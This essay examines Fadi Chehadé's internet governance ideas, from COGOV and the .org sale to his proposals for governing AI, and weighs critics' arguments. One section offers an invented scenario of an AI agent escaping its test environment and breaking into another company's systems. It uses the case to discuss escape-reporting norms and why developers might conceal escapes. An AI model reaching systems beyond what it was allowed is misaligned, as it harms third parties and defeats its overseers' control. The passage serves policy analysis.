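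At a session in Geneva in April 2019, two panel members presented early versions of the panel's governance models. Participants asked who would pay, why existing bodies weren't enough, and how the network of networks would prevent "land-grabs" by political and commercial interests. According to Digital Watch's *Road-testing governance models with the Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), the panel gave the ITU as an example of an organisation that might host an expert network. ICANN's leaders had tried to keep the ITU away from internet governance in 2013, so the example shows how far the proposal had moved from its origins, although hosting a discussion would give the ITU much less power than controlling the root.

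The Internet Governance Project called COGOV "actually an interesting idea" but asked what incentive anyone would have to join its networks or follow its norms. The pilot had already run into this problem. The reviewer also thought COGOV might be "dead upon arrival" because a UN panel had recommended it and the community had not built it. That criticism is also fair, though the internet community didn't build ICANN entirely by itself either.

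The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published a broader objection. Its reviewer doubted that methods that suited small groups of internet pioneers in the 1980s would suit a society that depends on digital technology, and thought that only organisations with large resources could navigate any of the three designs. On this view, copying ICANN's methods would also copy the participation problem that Mueller saw there.

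The UN's follow-up concentrated on the IGF Plus. EuroDIG's *NEWS on the Follow up Process on Digital Cooperation* records a survey on that model in spring 2020, a paper of options for the secretary-general in September, and a consultation in 2021 on giving the enlarged forum a high-level body. The simplest explanation is that the IGF already existed, with a UN mandate, established procedures and 114 national, regional and youth offshoots, while COGOV would have had to find platforms, funders and volunteers. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, gave a more substantive reason in CircleID's *The UN Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Governments were by then negotiating separately on trade, weapons, human rights and AI, and he thought an IGF Plus could link those talks and open them to outsiders.

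The consultations are weaker evidence that people had compared the models and rejected COGOV, because the national and regional IGFs that ran the 2020 survey asked about the model that would enlarge their own institution.

### The sale of .org

While the UN was consulting, Chehadé became involved in a dispute over the .org domain. The Public Interest Registry, a non-profit, had run .org since 2003 for its parent, the Internet Society, which supports the internet's technical community. On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society (2019) announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm only months old. The registry would become a for-profit company. The Internet Society disclosed the price, $1.135 billion, more than two weeks later, according to Domain Name Wire (2019), a trade news site.

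The two people listed on Ethos's website were its founder, Erik Brooks, who had been a managing partner at Abry, and Abusitta, now its "chief purpose officer". Chehadé was not listed, but on the day of the announcement Domain Name Wire found his name in the public ownership record for EthosCapital.org, which he had registered on 7 May. The registry later confirmed in a statement, quoted in DomainGang's *Dot .ORGy*, that his consultancy was advising Ethos.

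The date of that registration made people suspicious. ICANN was then deciding whether to remove the cap on .org prices, and did so at the end of June, although one analyst found that 98 per cent of the roughly 3,200 public comments opposed it. The Register's *Internet world despairs as non-profit .org sold for $$$$ to private equity* (2019) points out that Ethos became a company on 14 May, the day after ICANN indicated it would lift the cap, and concludes that the buyers had "intricate knowledge" of ICANN's processes. Chehadé certainly had that knowledge, but it isn't proof of inside information, because ICANN had published the proposal for comment. The Internet Society said Ethos first approached it in September, and ICANN said it learned of the sale from the announcement.

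The conflict of interest was easier to establish. Chehadé had joined Abry within weeks of leaving ICANN. In 2018 Abry bought Donuts, a large owner of new domains, and a senior ICANN executive then left to run it. That October the head of NTIA publicly urged ICANN to make its staff wait before taking industry jobs. But NTIA's contract with ICANN had ended in 2016, so NTIA could no longer use it to require such a rule, and ICANN still had none when the .org sale came up.

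Most critics worried about prices and control. A charity that has used the same .org address for twenty years can't easily move, so the registry's owner could charge it much more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also feared that the registry might threaten to suspend domains to please companies or governments that disliked the websites' content.

The sellers had a reasonable case. The registry had paid the Internet Society about $48 million in 2018, and the society could expect a similar income from investing the proceeds, without depending on a single business. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors and the society's founding president, supported the sale. Chehadé's client, Ethos, promised to limit price rises until June 2027, pay for projects that helped .org users, and create a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to the registry's policies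 on censorship and personal data. To win the public's trust, it offered to write these promises into the registry's contract with ICANN, so that ICANN could enforce them, rather than leave them as voluntary norms.

ICANN's board refused to approve the change of control on 30 April 2020. The contract required ICANN's approval, which it could not withhold unreasonably. In its resolution, ICANN objected that the registry would have to repay a $360 million loan taken out for the benefit of the buyer, the seller and their investors. The members of the Stewardship Council might not be independent, because the registry's own board would have to approve them. ICANN also objected that Ethos had never run a registry and would not fully disclose its investors, and that ICANN would have to enforce promises which the non-profit had kept through its own structure.

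California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, had subpoenaed ICANN in January and told it on 15 April that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". The board treated his letter as one reason among several. The other reasons were sufficient without it, but no one can know whether the board would have acted on them if a state official had not been threatening further action. The Empowered Community took no formal part in the decision.

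Ethos called the decision "a dangerous precedent", Murphy (2020) reported in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. The parties then cancelled the sale and did not appeal, according to the Public Interest Registry's *Continued Stability for .ORG*.

### "Geeks, not governments"

In early July 2020, about ten weeks after the refusal, Chehadé published the article *Keep the geeks in charge of the Internet*, in which he argued that "geeks, not governments" should control the internet's names and addresses. He warned that authoritarian states were again using the UN to seize control, and cited a proposal at the ITU for a new network standard. He also accused "extreme activist groups and democratic governments" of intruding on the work of bodies such as ICANN, and said that outside pressure would make those bodies easy prey for authoritarian regimes.

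On paper, this is compatible with his 2019 plan, in which engineers' institutions would keep the logical layer and new networks that included governments would write norms for the layer above. But the .org dispute didn't fit neatly into either layer, because the registry belongs to the logical layer while the arguments were about prices, censorship and the public interest. The Internet Society, which is as close to an engineers' institution as any, had agreed to the sale, and activists and an elected official had helped to stop it.

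Chehadé did not mention .org. His only example of intrusion by a democratic government was President Trump's threat to regulate social media companies, which had nothing to do with ICANN. He wrote that the engineers who built the internet had established ICANN, but left out the US government's part in creating it. He also left out the transition he had helped bring about, which would have been his best example of a government giving up control. The Taipei Times (2020) identified him only as a former head of ICANN. That same month, Domain Name Wire found that Ethos was listing him on its website as co-chief executive.

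## The proposal for AI and the case for and against it, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Slaughter and Chehadé called in *AI's Pugwash Moment* for scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Their model was a 1957 meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the US and the Soviet Union, discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. The movement that grew out of it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

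A Pugwash for AI could build on principles that the US, the EU, the OECD and UNESCO had already published. Its main job would be to connect the organisations involved and get measures adopted widely. Slaughter and Chehadé thought this would take several kinds of institution.

### Four institutions for AI

A paper by AI scholars that month had listed four functions for international institutions: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks. Slaughter and Chehadé started from that list and proposed the following:

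| Job | Institution | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor harm from AI | A central hub that gathers knowledge from many sources | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Act on dangers | A hierarchical body of states that can make and carry out decisions | "A functioning UN Security Council" |
| Spread AI's benefits | Many local centres, with a few hubs that turn ideas into action | None named |
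| Harmonise regulation | Digital co-governance | ICANN and the other internet bodies |

Slaughter and Chehadé use the internet model only for the last job. They chose it for that job because they thought AI was too broad and fast-moving for a few central regulators to manage. They added little to the 2019 scheme of expert networks and voluntary norms.

The body with power to decide was a change from 2019, when Chehadé had relied on existing governments to turn norms into law if persuasion failed. He and Slaughter now wrote that a knowledge hub "cannot take swift action", so another body must be able to. They were conceding a good deal to critics of voluntary norms, only three years after Chehadé had argued for "geeks, not governments" in the internet's own institutions.

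Slaughter and Chehadé did not explain who would belong to this body, what it could order or how it would enforce its orders. Five states can veto the Security Council's decisions, and two of them, the US and China, are home to the leading AI developers. The word "functioning" suggests that they saw this problem with their example. They did not propose a separate institution for geopolitical risk, though a new Security Council would presumably spend much of its time on it.

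### The scientists-only version

Nine months later, writing alone in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) left out the powerful body and proposed that no more than two dozen scientists draw up a framework for AI. Companies would adopt it voluntarily, and governments would enforce it "only when necessary", with laws based on the scientists' work. The scientists would come from all the main countries developing advanced AI, and the organisers would have to shield them from commercial and political pressure.

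The proposal's weak point is that it relies on companies to adopt the framework voluntarily. Chehadé himself writes that companies are competing so hard that safety is "a low priority for most businesses". If so, it is hard to see why they would accept a framework that slowed them down.

His precedents don't solve this. He cites Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, and the internet's inventors. But by his own account, Pugwash mattered because it led governments to sign treaties. The Asilomar guidelines later informed regulation. Internet protocols did spread voluntarily, but devices need them to communicate. The proposal is also less inclusive than ICANN, where businesses, individual users and civil society are all represented.

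Neither article mentions the end of American oversight in 2016. Chehadé seems to have made no later public statement on AI, and none at any time citing the transition as a precedent for governing AI. His biography for a conference in Qatar, Doha Forum's *Fadi Chehade*, credits him with leading the transition and doesn't mention AI.

### What the .ru request proves

The 2023 article gives one example of the internet institutions handling a political question. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN. Fedorov (2022) asked it to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic counterpart .рф, and .su, which dates from the Soviet Union. He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down four root servers in Russia. He argued that Russian websites were spreading propaganda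 and that these measures would help people find reliable information elsewhere.

The effects could have been enormous. The Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that Russia's domain managers counted more than 5.8 million names under the three domains. ICANN had never revoked a country's domain.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request two days later. He cited ICANN's neutrality and said its work on country domains is mostly checking requests from authorised people in the country concerned. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes him warning that acting on another country's request would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system.

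Slaughter and Chehadé conclude that such institutions can handle questions "from the technical to the political". The case supports a narrower claim, that ICANN kept out of a political question by applying a rule that left it almost nothing to decide. This is a good way to run a registry, but an AI regulator can't work like that because it has to judge whether conduct is too dangerous to allow.

The refusal was also a weak example of co-governance, because Marby answered the letter himself, although stakeholders had shaped the policies he applied. Emails forwarded by Peregrine (2022) in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* show that ICANN's staff then sent his reply to community leaders for their information.

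Mueller counts the refusal as evidence of ICANN's neutrality since the transition, according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. ICANN did resist strong moral pressure, but it did not have to resist the US government, because the White House reportedly also thought it "ill-advised" to limit Russians' access to the internet. A request from the US government would have been a much better test of what changed in 2016.

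ICANN could have carried out part of the request but chose not to. It pointed out that independent operators run the root server system, but the Congressional Research Service notes that ICANN itself controlled the four servers on Fedorov's list. Switching them off would have had little effect on Russians, because other servers would have taken over the traffic, though perhaps more slowly.

Slaughter and Chehadé also confuse the root zone with the root servers. They write that 12 institutions in four countries manage the root zone, and that ICANN coordinates but does not control it. Those institutions, in the US, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, operate the root servers. The root zone is the file that Verisign maintains for ICANN and sends to those institutions.

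Netnod, one of the server operators, explains in *What are root name servers?* that the operators "have no authority to alter the content". In their joint *FAQ*, the operators promise to serve the file complete and unmodified, and warn that they may ignore requests to block a country's domain. ICANN can't command them, so the article is right that some power is dispersed. But its error wrongly suggests that a dozen equal institutions jointly decide which domains exist. The system works because there is one authoritative file, and AI has no equivalent.

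### An illustration: agents that leave their test environments

The following example, with invented details, illustrates what co-governance could do for AI. Chehadé has not discussed it.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, for example by writing code and using websites. Developers often test them in closed environments. Suppose an agent gets out of its environment during a test and breaks into another company's computers. The developer discovers the break-in from its logs, but the other company doesn't know about it.

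Following the five steps of the 2019 design, the organisers would treat this as a transnational issue, because the developer and the victim may be in different countries. They would recruit about a dozen experts from AI companies, cybersecurity teams, independent testing groups and public agencies. Within a year, the network might publish a norm with these parts:

- a definition of an escape as any case in which an agent reaches a system that its testers did not mean it to reach, whether or not it does damage
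- a deadline of 24 hours for warning the system's owner, and 30 days for a full report
- a standard form that covers what the agent had access to, how it got out and how the developer noticed
- checks of the developer's logs by an outside auditor
- a panel to settle disputes over what counts as an escape.

This would be useful because developers would all count the same thing, and one company's report could help the others close the same gap. The reports could go to the knowledge hub that Slaughter and Chehadé want, since one of their examples of a hub is an American system for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Specialists would probably also write a better technical definition than a parliament, and could update it sooner.

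Companies that report honestly would look worse than those that don't. A developer that reports ten escapes seems more dangerous than a rival that has had twenty and reports none. Reports may also invite lawsuits. An auditor could expose the rival, but only if the rival granted access.

Governments, as large customers, could change that calculation by refusing to buy from developers that had not adopted the reporting norm. Accascina proposes a similar incentive in *Who Checks the Models?*, where the UN would lead independent testing of advanced AI, on the pattern of the World Health Organization's approval scheme for medicines, and government purchasing would encourage developers to take part. Purchasing conditions would put more pressure on companies than moral appeals, but a developer with few government customers could still ignore them.

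Someone needs legal power over such a developer. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission, which can also demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. But an escape that harmed nobody might not count as a serious incident, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

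The voluntary norm would be most useful for collecting reports of near misses that the law doesn't cover. A regulator would have to step in if a company concealed an escape, withheld its logs or continued a test that endangered others. If the Commission lacked the power to do so, legislators would have to pass a better law, for which the network could supply a definition.

### Why rivals would cooperate

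The reporting norm has an incentive problem that the root zone does not. Mueller made this point in a 2024 speech (Internet Governance Project, 2024). He said he laughed when he saw the UN, the OECD or groups of experts call for global governance of AI, and asked, "What is their point of leverage for governance?" He argued that AI has no central root zone and no "Nash equilibrium" on a shared set of names to bring everyone together.

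In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The shared root is an example, because a country that breaks away by itself hurts its own users and businesses.

Suppose two AI developers agree to run a safety test that delays each new model by three months. Each has an incentive to skip the test whatever the other does, because skipping lets it release first if the other tests and keeps it from falling behind if the other doesn't. This is true even if both would prefer that everyone tested. Customers, insurers or courts can change these incentives, but a published norm can't do so alone.

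Some parts of AI are more like the internet than others. If agents from different companies are going to buy things from one another, they will need a common format for identifying themselves, and each company that adopts it makes it more useful to the next. Co-governance could probably work well there. Safety is harder to govern this way, because an unsafe agent may still use the common format correctly.

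The politics also differ. In 2014 the US was prepared to give up its contract, but no government holds an equivalent position in AI, let alone one it wants to give up. Mueller points out that domain names were new, so almost no national government already had authority over them, and that the US still took 16 years longer to give up its role than it had planned in 1998. AI, by contrast, already matters to armies, intelligence agencies and industrial policy.

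Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society and a researcher at Stanford, makes a related argument in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026). He writes that people wanted "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants one world with one AI. Most users and governments want more competing systems, and many countries see a national AI as a way to protect their language and autonomy. He adds that ICANN has a steady income because domain names must be unique and registries can charge for them. Some of that money pays for meetings and helps people take part. Chehadé's networks would depend on volunteers and donors.

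Leaving AI to national governments also has problems. In his 2025 book, Mueller warns that states often turn technology into a weapon or put surveillance ahead of the public good. He told Hendrix that AI poses the same basic problem as the internet, because the technology is global and rival states won't cooperate to govern it. Open models make national control even harder, since anyone can copy them. But he also doubted that private multistakeholder bodies could impose hard rules, and said he did not know where the answer would come from.

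Mueller also questions whether AI is one thing to govern. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) treats it as part of a global system of computers, networks, data and software. On that view, a general institution for AI has too vague a task. This objection applies less to Chehadé's networks than to his powerful central body, because each network would handle one defined issue, such as reporting escapes.

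### What is worth borrowing

The case for the internet's methods rests on expertise, speed and legitimacy across borders. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only networked, distributed cooperation can keep pace with AI, and oppose consolidating it in one place. Chehadé similarly feared that the EU's AI Act would be out of date by the time it took effect.

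Speed is the least convincing of these advantages. A small network can write a rule quickly, as the World Economic Forum's pilot on industrial devices showed, but companies were slow to adopt that rule. Expertise is a stronger reason, since governments need people who know how the systems fail. Legitimacy could be the most valuable, though that depends on who takes part. Companies and users may trust a rule more if people from many countries helped write it than if it came from Washington or Beijing.

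Kleinwächter, the former ICANN director, would govern AI with the internet's openness and shared decision-making among stakeholders, but with much more regulation. He is one of the few people to bring the transition itself into the argument, and he uses it as a contrast with AI. In CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* (2026), he notes that the technical community has run the registries without high risks since the 2016 transition. He argues that AI is different because the dangers are greater and because systems can act on their own, in the worst case by choosing whom to kill.

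The question of legitimacy came up in early 2026, when Chris McElroy, who had taken part in several internet governance groups, asked in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* what AI's governors could learn from ICANN. Mok replied that the two problems were too different for one to be a model for the other. He still thought AI needed ICANN's bottom-up decision-making and sharing of power, but he could find neither in AI governance.

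Sophia Bekele answered him in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, 2026). She has a personal stake, because her company, DotConnectAfrica, fought ICANN for years over the right to run .africa. The company won an independent review, which found that ICANN's board had broken ICANN's bylaws, but a court later blocked the company's case on a procedural ground. She alleges staff misconduct that no trial examined.

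Bekele argues that ICANN's mandate is too narrow for AI and its remedies too weak. By her account, applicants have spent millions of dollars on legal fees for reviews and gained little even when they won. One applicant won its case and $235,000 in fees but still did not get .inc, .llc or .llp. Another dispute, over .persiangulf, ended in January 2026 after 11 years, when it emerged that the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018. Some of these disputes began before the 2016 reforms, so they are not a fair test of the whole current system. Bekele also chose the cases and has reason to choose bad ones. Still, they show a gap in Chehadé's plan, which offers a way to settle disputes but no way to make a powerful party remedy the harm when it loses.

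Bekele also thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a model. Mok replied that he had argued the opposite, and Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model". By the end they agreed that AI governance should not copy ICANN. Mok still valued ICANN's inclusion of civil society from the start, while Bekele thought inclusion was worth little without a remedy.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

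The UN has built something that partly resembles the 2023 plan. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to CircleID, the UN formally set up the panel in February 2026, with 40 experts from around the world. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist.

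The panel closely resembles Slaughter and Chehadé's knowledge hub. It is larger than the group of scientists Chehadé wanted in 2024, and it is meant to inform governments, whereas his scientists would write the rules themselves. UN member states voted on its membership, so it also lacks the self-organisation he admired in internet bodies.

The Dialogue held its first meeting in July 2026. It received more than 1,500 written contributions beforehand, and people outside government could speak. But according to a United Nations transcript, the intended result was insights and "possible priority actions" for a summary by the co-chairs. The Dialogue is therefore more like the Internet Governance Forum than a set of networks that write detailed norms, and it has none of the powers of a Security Council.

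The US voted against the appointment of the panel's members. Later that February, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." China supports the UN process but is also promoting its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Countries can join one body, both or neither without losing access to AI. The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York in June 2027, and the General Assembly will review the Compact that autumn.
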